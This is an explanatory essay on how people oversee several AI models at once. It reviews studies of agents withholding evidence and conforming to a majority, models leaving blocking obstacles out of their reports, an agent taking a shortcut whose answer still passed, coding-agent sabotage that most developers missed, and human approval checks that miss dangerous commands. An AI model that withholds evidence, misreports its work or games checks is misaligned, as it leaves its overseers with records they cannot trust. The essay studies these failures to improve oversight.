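Models that reason at length before answering withheld less but privately adopted the majority's answer more often, which lowered their critical rate. For all six models tested both ways, teams gained more from discussion when reasoning was off or, for one model, at its lowest setting. The reasoning models also tended to share notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right answer. An analyst who asks such models to "be honest about disagreements" may get honest answers and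 still not see the restatement note.

### Obstacles missing from a model's report

A finding can also get lost when only one model is involved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the summary in OpenAI's safety report, which says the models otherwise performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

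If the extraction model can't open the newer filing and fills in the freight figure from the old one, the table has no gap. The next models then have no discrepancy to flag, so an audit of their discussion would find no suppressed disagreement. A log of the extraction model's actions might show the failed attempt to open the file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. An analyst could similarly instruct every model to list the files it failed to open, although OpenAI's result covers only its own models.

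### Correction or conformity

Agreement after a discussion may also be genuine. If one model quotes the restatement note and the other three change their answers to 10.1%, the discussion has done what the analyst wanted. Zhu and colleagues describe a review that worked this way, in which the reviewer pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two misplaced breathing tubes and asked whether the paper answered the question.

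This objection doesn't explain the suppressed minorities in the medical audit, because the test's answer key showed that the minority was right. But the audit didn't count how often teams rightly rejected wrong minority answers, so it can't show whether discussion did more harm than good. Final accuracy is a better guide to that. Some teams were more accurate than a single copy of their model, but many were less accurate when the model was already strong alone.

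The objection applies more strongly to the withholding rate. Mansuri and colleagues count an agent as withholding whenever it publicly joins the majority against its previous private answer, even if new evidence has persuaded it. In the reasoning models, the shared evidence favored the majority in most of these rounds, and the private answer moved too. Many of these agents may therefore have responded sensibly to the evidence they could see. But that evidence depended on which notes the others had chosen to share, so a team can reach a false consensus even if each agent follows the evidence it has.

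An analyst can tell correction from conformity only if the log records each model's answer before it saw the others', everything it then received, and its later answer with the source for the change. If a model moves from 10.1% to 3.4% after reading only that three others answered 3.4%, it has conformed. If it received a passage from the filings between its two answers, it may have corrected itself, and the analyst can check whether the passage supports the change. The model's own explanation isn't enough, because it can write a plausible one after conforming.

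A separate private answer isn't conclusive either. In the hiring experiment, the private query also included the other agents' published answers, so the private answer was subject to some of the same influence. A better test would be to rerun the question on two copies of the model, giving one only the new evidence and the other only the other models' answers. If only the second copy switches, the evidence was not the reason for the switch. For a single freight figure, though, it is quicker to open the filing.

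### Copying answers between chat windows

Copying answers by hand usually splits the record this comparison needs across separate logs. If the analyst pastes GPT's answer into Claude's window, Claude's log shows it as a message from the analyst. Unless the analyst labels it, the log doesn't show that it came from a model, or which one. OpenAI's log has the original answer but no sign that Claude received it. If the analyst copied only "3.4%", Claude's log also lacks GPT's reasoning and any warning GPT gave about the restatement.

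Copying can also change the answers. An operator who opens a new chat and pastes in three other models' conclusions creates a situation much like one Ni and Zou tested, in which a model saw other agents' answers before giving its own. Qwen3.5-4B conformed 62% of the time in that situation, compared with 8% when it could see its own earlier answer. The test used small models and scripted agents, so the percentages won't carry over to a commercial chatbot. A single scripted agent changed a model's answer only 0% to 10% of the time, which suggests that pasting in one conclusion is less risky than pasting in three that agree.

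It is safer to get an answer from every model before showing it any other answer, and to save those first answers in one file. The analyst can then return to the same conversations, where each model's own answer is still visible, and paste in the relevant passage from the filings instead of another model's conclusion. Staying in the same conversation has a drawback, because Vaid found that starting a fresh one removed most of the tendency for cheating to carry over to new work. Some displays keep minority answers in view automatically, but with separate chat windows the analyst has to record them. A line such as "Claude first answered 10.1%, changed after being shown GPT's answer" is enough to show where to look.

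## Laboratory studies of people checking automated work

Suppose the model that answered 10.1% keeps its answer, and the analyst's screen shows it beside the other three. The analyst still has to look at it, suspect that the majority is wrong, and know how to find out which answer is right. Decades ago, psychologists and engineers began using flight simulators to test how well people do this.

### Attention to a system that usually works

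In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The operator must still watch for faults and take over when one occurs, which requires manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator brings the output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator whose plant is automated can gradually come to perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also need time to switch from watching to controlling (Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020).

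Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured the lapse in attention in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. In one condition, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. In the other, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

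After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using the one whose reliability changed. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected them very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So people could see the malfunctions but stopped looking for them when they had other work to do.

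With three tasks, attention to one leaves less for the others. Pilots shift their attention to the steering because the aircraft drifts as soon as they neglect it, while neglecting the automated routine usually has no consequences. An analyst who is answering one model's question while another model finishes a table is in much the same position, because the question stays open until it is answered and the table is probably fine.

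Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of complacency and automation bias reports complacency in experts as well as beginners and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice makes the manual tasks easier, but it also gives people many more checks in which they find no errors. Someone who has opened the filings 200 times without finding an error has more reason to skip the next check than someone who has done so ten times.

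The experiment had only one automated system, so it is unclear whether an operator with tools from four vendors would behave like the more alert group. The tools differ from one another in reliability, but each tool's own reliability may be steady.

### Faults that pass the visible checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how often people catch *silent defects* in an AI agent's work. A silent defect is a fault that passes the visible checks and gives no warning, so a person can look straight at it and see nothing wrong.

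Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, failed the automatic checks for another, and had a defect that the checks missed for the third. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read, run and edit the code, or question the agent. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example did not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

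Participants resolved 28 of the 71 usable silent-defect tasks, or 39%. Success depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing program, but only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
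| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved the other two defects without a targeted check. Almost everyone did some checking, but it was often generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not see what it meant. The analyst could make the same mistake by seeing 10.1% beside 3.4% and assuming that one model defined freight differently.

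Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for resolved tasks and 3.49 for missed ones, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 reported checking more thoroughly on the one they caught.

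Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect after finding it, so the gap overstates how much longer the checking took. Spending longer didn't guarantee success. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, which almost everyone failed, and 6.1 on the billing task, which most people got right. They went without typing for 62% of the time in resolved tasks, compared with 43% in missed ones, perhaps because they stopped to read or think.

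Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful only very briefly, but the 9% comes from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Participants caught silent defects at almost the same rate before the visible failure in a round (39%) as after it (40%). That comparison is hard to interpret because everyone in the second round had already seen a visible failure in the first.

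The 39% doesn't estimate how often working programmers catch defects. Four of every six tasks contained a fault, and one participant began to suspect traps, which probably made people more careful than usual, while another made less effort because nothing was at stake. Everyone supervised one agent on one task at a time, so competition from other tasks can't explain the misses. An analyst directing several models has to divide attention, as the pilots did, and also has to know what to test, which the programmers often didn't know.

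### Accepting and correcting suggestions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, on a task closer to the cost report. They recruited 2,784 people online to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed the table and a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had written these figures themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

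Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The extra work made this group accept more of the wrong suggestions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites as an example of how mental shortcuts lead to automation bias. But the group also accepted more of the correct ones, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accepting more suggestions of both kinds would do less harm with a more reliable AI, although the analyst cares mainly about the wrong figures that get through.

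People caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could find only by applying the reporting rules. The old freight figure could be either of the last two kinds of error. Most people would probably spot it if the old and restated figures were in one table under clear headings, but far fewer would if they had to know which filing takes precedence.

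Even 68% is not impressive on this test. A person who rejected every suggestion without reading the table would have scored 57%.

Three wrong suggestions at the start did not affect later accuracy, whereas people in *Looks Fine to Me* were briefly more cautious after a visible failure. This may be because nothing on these screens marked the early suggestions as wrong, so only people who caught them had a reason to become suspicious. The average times imply that people finished all ten tables in about nine minutes, whereas complacency in the flight simulation appeared after about 20 minutes.

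Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants had no effect either. Accountability may work better than a small payment. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Online participants may feel less accountable than an analyst who signs a report, because they are unlikely to hear about a wrong answer again.

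People with more favorable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, and fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude survey, so something else about these people could explain the difference. Because the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, it also can't show how many of the errors people would have made on their own.

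Specialists may do better on tasks in their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether a sample was above a 25% threshold. In another 29, the advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make them give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did give in under time pressure, their estimates were further off.

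The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across experiments. Five of the studies that reported automation bias used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. This suggests that results from crowd workers overstate the problem for an experienced analyst, although Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are also affected.

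Many of these experiments measure only whether people follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, lists this as a limitation of its aircraft-identification task. The reviewing model's approval of the cost report includes nothing about the freight figure, so the analyst has no wrong advice about that figure to follow.

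### Learning a task with AI assistance

People need to understand a task to check it, and they may learn less about it when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library.

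In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group that used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group that didn't. They report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The largest gap was in questions about finding errors in code, the skill an operator most needs. One likely reason is that people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one, and had to work out the causes themselves. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

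Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants left all the coding to it, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they scored 86% in 24 minutes. Four who kept asking it to find or check their mistakes took 31 minutes and scored 24%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out. People who ask good questions might have scored well under any conditions.

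Other experiments have had mixed results. The same review describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The decline was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial in which the ChatGPT group scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a later unassisted skill test.

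Shen and Tamkin measured what people learned in about an hour but did not test whether they could supervise an agent. *Looks Fine to Me* offers a possible link between knowledge and supervision, because self-rated beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The trend is rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Someone who learned a library by delegating would plausibly miss more defects later in code that uses it, but neither experiment followed people from learning a library to checking such code.

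### Whether overseeing AI weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who supervise agents stop practicing the underlying work and gradually lose the skill to judge it. They also lose track of what the agents are doing, tire of approval requests, and start relying on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent explanation. As the agents become more capable, the person supervising them becomes less prepared for the rare case that needs intervention.

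Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents by users' reactions. If tired people approve plans for being easy to read, training on those approvals could favor plans that are easy to approve. People would then be even less likely to check the next generation of agents' plans carefully.

Studies have found that people stop watching steady automation within half an hour when they have other tasks, and that they can learn less about a task when AI helps with it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged. They cite an essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues as well, in which people who used a language model had lower brain connectivity, though this is quite different from failing to spot a wrong figure.

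The claim that overseeing agents for months makes people worse at it is an inference from these pieces. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop through training as a possibility and give no measurements of it. To test the central claim, researchers would measure how well people find errors, randomly assign some to supervise agents for several months and the rest to do the work themselves, and then measure both groups again.

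Two results in *Looks Fine to Me* fit the claim poorly. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. They didn't check more often the second time, but more of their checks led them to recognize the defect. People who regularly delegated work to agents were also no worse at catching defects than those who seldom did. Neither result is much evidence about months of use, and the improvement may partly reflect familiarity with the test. Still, people can get better at oversight when they find out what they missed, though they rarely find out when a defect stays silent.

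To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as they happen. They also argue that agents' abilities are growing faster than researchers can study the effects on people. Both points are reasons to doubt that adaptation will be easy, but they don't show that it won't happen.

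### When it makes sense not to check

Fewer checks are not always a sign of declining oversight. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* described checking important work closely and letting minor work through, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgment. A check is worth making if:

chance of a fault × chance that the check finds it × cost of the fault > cost of the check

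Suppose 2% of the extraction model's figures are wrong, and checking a figure against the filing takes 3 minutes and finds 90% of errors. If a wrong figure in the client's report would cause 5 hours of rework, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 300 = 5.4 minutes, so it is worth making. If the figure appears only in an internal note that takes 20 minutes to correct, the check saves an average of about 0.4 minutes, so the analyst should skip it.

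The value of a check also depends on how many errors it finds. If it found only 39% of them, the overall rate in *Looks Fine to Me*, it would save 2.3 minutes on the client's report and would no longer be worth the 3 minutes it takes. A person who has learned that their checks seldom find anything may be right to stop making them, but would do better to find a different check.

The analyst doesn't know the chance of a fault and has to estimate it from experience. Twenty tables without an apparent error are weaker evidence than they seem. If one table in ten were wrong, an analyst whose checks were perfect would still find no errors in 20 tables 12% of the time, and one whose checks caught 39% of errors would find none 45% of the time. An analyst who stops checking gets no further evidence and won't notice if a vendor's update makes the model worse. Checking a few low-value figures at random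 keeps the estimate up to date, so it can be worth the time even when, by the formula, they should be skipped.

### Testing one person with several agents and vendors

The flight simulation, the coding tasks and the emissions tables each used a single automated system. The robot experiments varied the number of machines, but a stuck robot is easier to notice than a wrong freight figure. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published work on how people could keep up with checking everything AI produces when it automates research.

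A direct test could give people the same total amount of work from one agent, from four agents by one vendor, or from four agents by different vendors. Keeping the amount of work equal would separate the effect of switching between agents from the effect of having more to read. Another group could see identical outputs under four vendors' names and in four windows. If their results matched those of the group with real vendors, the names and windows would explain the effect, rather than differences between the models.

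To test whether agreement between vendors' models makes people stop checking, researchers would plant some faults in only one agent's output and repeat others across agents from several vendors. They would also need a group that does the work without AI, participants who know the subject and are accountable for the result, and sessions well over 20 minutes long. They would have to count how often participants reject correct work, because someone who rejects everything catches every fault.

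Such an experiment would need about 360 planted faults in each condition to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 40% from one of 30%, even if researchers treat every fault as independent. *Looks Fine to Me* had 71 in total. If only one task in 20 contained a fault, which is closer to normal work than four in six, each condition would need about 7,200 tasks, or 720 hours of checking at 6 minutes per task.

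## Interviews, surveys and records from working practice

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from people who already direct several agents at work. Interviews, first-hand accounts and logs show what these operators do and where they feel overloaded, but rarely how many faults they miss.

### Three sessions at once

*ParallelPilot* presents a tool built after interviews with 14 developers at Microsoft Research, the researchers' own organization. On average, the developers estimated doing 45% of their coding with several AI sessions in parallel, 49% with a single session and 6% without AI. Eight typically ran three sessions at once, and most ran two to four. One had sent small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. Many also mixed vendors' tools. Eleven used Copilot, ten Claude, six ChatGPT, four Codex and four Cursor, an average of 2.5 of these tools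 each.

The developers mostly started extra sessions to fill the time they spent waiting for a build, a test or another agent. The extra sessions then used up that free time. One developer with five or six sessions running was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

All 14 developers described extra work in coordinating and monitoring the sessions. After working in another window, one could no longer remember, or even find, the instructions in the first. The developers watched for four signs that a session needed them: it had finished, had a question, had hit an error, or was taking unusually long. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but developers missed them most often, so agents sat idle, much like Cummings and Mitchell's simulated drones.

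Ten developers arranged their screens to see every session at a glance but still missed updates when they looked away. Seven kept written notes on what each session had done and decided. One of them caught up by reading such notes and said "I'm not looking at code". Relying on notes saves time, but if the agent never mentioned that a file was missing, the developer probably wouldn't find out from the notes.

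The interviews show how many sessions participants chose to run, not how many they could check properly, so three sessions is not a measured limit. The researchers recruited the 14 participants, half of them PhD interns, by asking on an internal mailing list for people with extensive experience of parallel sessions.

### Where the supervising happens

Park and colleagues recruited 20 developers and watched them work, but left one out of the analysis because that developer couldn't use their usual tools in the session. Each developer spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own project while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise agents.

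In the resulting scheme, a developer who finds a fault in review either instructs the agent again or fixes the fault by hand, then reviews again. Some developers finish by writing what they learned into a file that agents read at the start of later tasks. An operator could carry context between vendors' models with little effort by giving them all the same file.

Park and colleagues then used the scheme to sort 102 Reddit threads about coding agents, containing 12,912 comments. In the first 30 threads, they marked 1,114 relevant excerpts. About a third (366) concerned review, compared with 73 for monitoring and 40 for fixing faults by hand. These counts reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The researchers had also picked the threads with the most discussion of supervision.

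Some of the developers on Reddit mixed vendors on purpose. One had models from different providers audit each other's work because each model had "its own biases and blindspots". Another had Claude write a plan and Codex criticize it until the two agreed. A third built a relay that passed messages between Claude and Codex and froze if anything odd happened, so the developer could step in. None of them reported how many faults these arrangements caught. The second arrangement is the riskiest because it stops once the models agree, even if the plan is wrong.

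### One person and a software factory

In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running a software company alone. Groth used both Claude Code and Codex every day, with separate sessions for bugs, new features, the website and marketing. The sessions had no access to each other, and Groth was "the only connection between them". Groth had to copy and paste customers' bug reports from the support session into a coding session, and remember which agent was changing which part of the code.

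In September 2026 Groth put a coordinating model in charge, first in Codex and about a month later in Claude Code. Each project now has its own coordinating model, and another model above them sends Groth a daily digest of what needs a decision. In the two weeks from the end of September, the agents made 2,028 commits (saved sets of changes) to the app Backdrop, more than it had received in the previous five years. A second app took in 662 pull requests (proposed code changes) in five days.

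Reading only those 662 for eight hours a day would have given Groth 3.6 minutes for each. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the short tasks in which they missed the defect. But the system also has a fresh agent review each change before it goes in, so Groth doesn't review everything alone.

The commit counts exaggerate the increase in work. Groth used to work for a day or more before saving a commit, so the 363 commits from January to early September cover larger pieces of work. The biggest jump also came after Groth switched to a new Claude model, so the account doesn't show how much of it came from the layout and how much from the model. The account is also a limited test of mixed vendors, because within about a week of the switch all of Backdrop's pull requests came from Claude Code.

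Cate (2026), in *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory*, reports about 50 pull requests a day from a similar set-up. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours.

Such accounts show that one person can keep enough agents busy to produce changes at this rate, but they can't show how many faults reached customers or whether the person would have produced something better with fewer agents. People whose set-up failed are also less likely to write about it, and a writer who has just adopted a new set-up can't yet know which defects will surface in six months.

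### Who caught the errors in three X-ray experiments

Logs are a more reliable record of who noticed what. For *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message from three experiments at a US research facility. One scientist directed a coordinating model and four subordinate agents that ran the instrument, analyzed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots.

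Another AI model then went through the logs to find each correction, who had introduced the error and who had caught it first. For the errors of the four subordinate agents, the results were:

| First caught by | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that made the error | 8 | 14 | 17 |
| Another subordinate agent | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| The coordinating model | 12 | 31 | 23 |
| The scientist | 3 (12%) | 8 (12%) | 15 (26%) |
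| Total | 24 | 64 | 57 |

The scientist also caught 23%, 5% and 17% of the coordinating model's own errors in the three runs.

These percentages are shares of the errors that someone caught, with each error credited to whoever caught it first. They are not detection rates, because the totals leave out errors that everyone missed. The scientist may never have had a chance to notice an error if the agent that made it corrected it within a minute, so the 12% doesn't mean that the scientist overlooked the other 88%. Between 32% and 41% of all corrections were minor, fixing a mistaken statement without requiring any change to the work.

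The kind of error the scientist caught is more informative than how many there were. In the third run, the agents were supposed to be able to place measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the coordinating model confirmed that the setting was correct. The scientist saw from the plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, because the setting had no effect. Similarly, the analyst could look at the freight figures in the table instead of asking a model whether it had used the restated filing. The agents also caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors, such as a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

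All three runs used mainly one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so they provide no evidence about mixing vendors. A newer Claude model did the audit. Two OpenAI models then checked its accounts of the corrections and confirmed 84% and 79% of them, and a person confirmed 18 of 21. The experiments also involved only one scientist, and the rise from 12% to 26% is based on so few errors that it could be due to chance.

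### Right numbers from the wrong method

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe errors that would appear in a log of corrections only if someone had looked for them. For the research institute Data & Society, they observed a computational biology laboratory where a team tests Claude Code, Codex and other agents on ordinary laboratory tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had done the work. Comparing the answer with one from another vendor's model would not have revealed it, because both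 answers could have been close to correct.

In another task, agents labeled when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher could quickly check a plot of the labels, because a walking fly's left and right legs alternate and one line should rise as the other falls. This check can reveal that an agent has plotted the wrong thing. But the agents also had to pass data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. A mistake there shifts every label by one video frame, which the check would miss because the plot still looks right. A mismatch between calendar and financial years could go unnoticed in the analyst's report in the same way.

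Reading the full record of agents' messages is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents' log ran to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read at a typical speed and much longer to understand.

The fieldwork shows how faults of this kind arise and how experts find them, but not how common they are. The team was also testing the agents, so its members had reference answers and time to investigate, both of which an analyst with a deadline usually lacks.

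### How often people click "approve"

Vendors have far more data on daily use than any interviewer does. One analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests that Claude Code shows them but reject 39% of the plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

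Approving 97% of requests would be correct if 97% were harmless, and Anthropic acknowledges that most requests probably are. The difference between requests and plans still suggests that people read plans more closely, or at least have more opinions about them. A plan arrives once, before work starts, while permission requests can interrupt an operator dozens of times a day.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic filter blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Even the early rate is far below the perfect score that Turan's fatigue formula starts from.

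The testers added little to the filter. They refused 15% of the commands that the filter blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the filter alone. The testers were therefore more likely to miss a command if the filter had missed it too.

Anthropic published these results to promote the filter, which it was making the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have approved commands they would have refused on their own computers. But the low rate is consistent with a separate study, cited in *ParallelPilot*, in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent.

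More experienced users switch off more approval requests but still keep some control. The Decoder reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, or they may just give Claude harder tasks, which give them more reason to interrupt.

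One vendor's logs also omit much of what an operator does when using several vendors' tools. If someone approves a change in Claude Code without reading it and then has Codex review it, Anthropic's data shows only the approval.

### Whether review is the bottleneck

In the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues studied, developers wrote about review more than any other part of supervision, and it was also the part they handed to other agents most extensively. This suggests that review takes a lot of effort, but it doesn't show that other work has to wait for it.

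Anthropic (2026) reports that its staff and agents merged about 2,500 code changes a day into its software in May and over 30,000 a day in September. It identifies the systems that store, build and test the code as the bottleneck. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart of these changes, which shows about 17,000 a day earlier in September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9, so 30,000 looks more like the busiest day than an average. Anthropic also moved from pull requests to a new review system between May and September. If the new system encourages smaller changes, part of the twelvefold rise comes from splitting the same work into more changes.

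Cate first had to deal with work that stalled when it was nearly done, and then with features too big to move. Groth blames the time spent carrying information between sessions. *The Conductor Developer*, an essay by a software practitioner, argues that the scarce resource is human attention, not verification.

These sources disagree less than they seem to. Work queues up for review only if it has to wait for a person. A team that lets agents approve most changes has no such queue, so its next-slowest step becomes the bottleneck, whether or not the agents catch the faults. The number of merged changes doesn't measure how well anyone checked them. Reviewing, answering agents' questions and carrying context also take up the same person's attention, so a developer who blames review and one who blames attention may be describing the same overload.

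Nearly all of this evidence comes from software work, and even the X-ray and biology agents did much of their work by writing and running code. Programmers have automatic tests, a record of every change and a way to undo most changes. The analyst has none of these for a sentence about freight costs and can't withdraw the report once a client has acted on it. The analyst would therefore have to do a larger share of the checking, so review could become the bottleneck with far fewer agents than Groth runs. Pyo and colleagues' diaries and the interviews with small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria cover other kinds of work, but neither study measured how many errors people missed.

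## Legal and technical evidence on who answers for a failure

Suppose the client reads that freight costs were nearly flat, signs a long shipping contract on that basis and loses $50,000. "Who is responsible?" could mean who caused the loss, who could have prevented it, who has to pay for it, or who gets the blame.

The extraction model caused the error by copying the old freight figure. The analyst's set-up was also a cause, because a reviewing model with the filings might have caught the error. The analyst could have prevented the loss by spending about three minutes comparing one figure with the filing. The extraction model's vendor could have made its model more reliable in general, but had no reason to know about this restatement. A legal claim would normally start with the analyst, because the client has no contract with any of the vendors. The analyst will probably also get the blame,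 since no one else's name is on the report.

Here the person who could most easily have prevented the loss also gets blamed, which seems fair. In other cases, the person blamed is not always the one who could most easily have prevented the loss.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described *the problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, and rejected blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively. He would ask whether the outcome would have happened without that person's act or omission, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. The cost report also had many contributors, but most of them were software, which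 can't compensate a client.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave a *responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them controls what it does. When a machine learns its behavior, neither may be able to predict it well enough to control it, and Matthias concluded that holding either responsible would then be unjust. Nobody at the vendor told the extraction model to prefer old filings, and the analyst couldn't have predicted that it would use one here.

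In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, in which the person blamed had little control. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator takes the blame for a failure and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. The reviewing model's approval was similarly misleading, since it covered only whether the draft matched the table.

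Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to AI agents. They argue that people can oversee an agent effectively only if they know what it can and can't do, and can see enough of its actions, control its behavior, and intervene in time. A person who signs off when these conditions aren't met is there mainly to take the blame.

### Operators who choose their own arrangement

An operator who picked the models, decided what each would see and took payment for the result can hardly claim to have had no control. The analyst chose to use four models and to keep the filings from one of them. Matthias's argument also seems to require too much foresight. The analyst only had to know that models sometimes copy wrong figures and that the client would rely on those figures, not predict this particular error.

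This reply is convincing for the freight figure, because the analyst had the filing and knew how to read it. It is less convincing when checking is harder. Checking a report's 300 figures at three minutes each, for example, takes 15 hours. A self-employed analyst who accepted a one-day deadline is still responsible, because accepting it made proper checking impossible. If an employer set the deadline and required the four models, the employer made proper checking impossible, and the analyst who signs is in a moral crumple zone.

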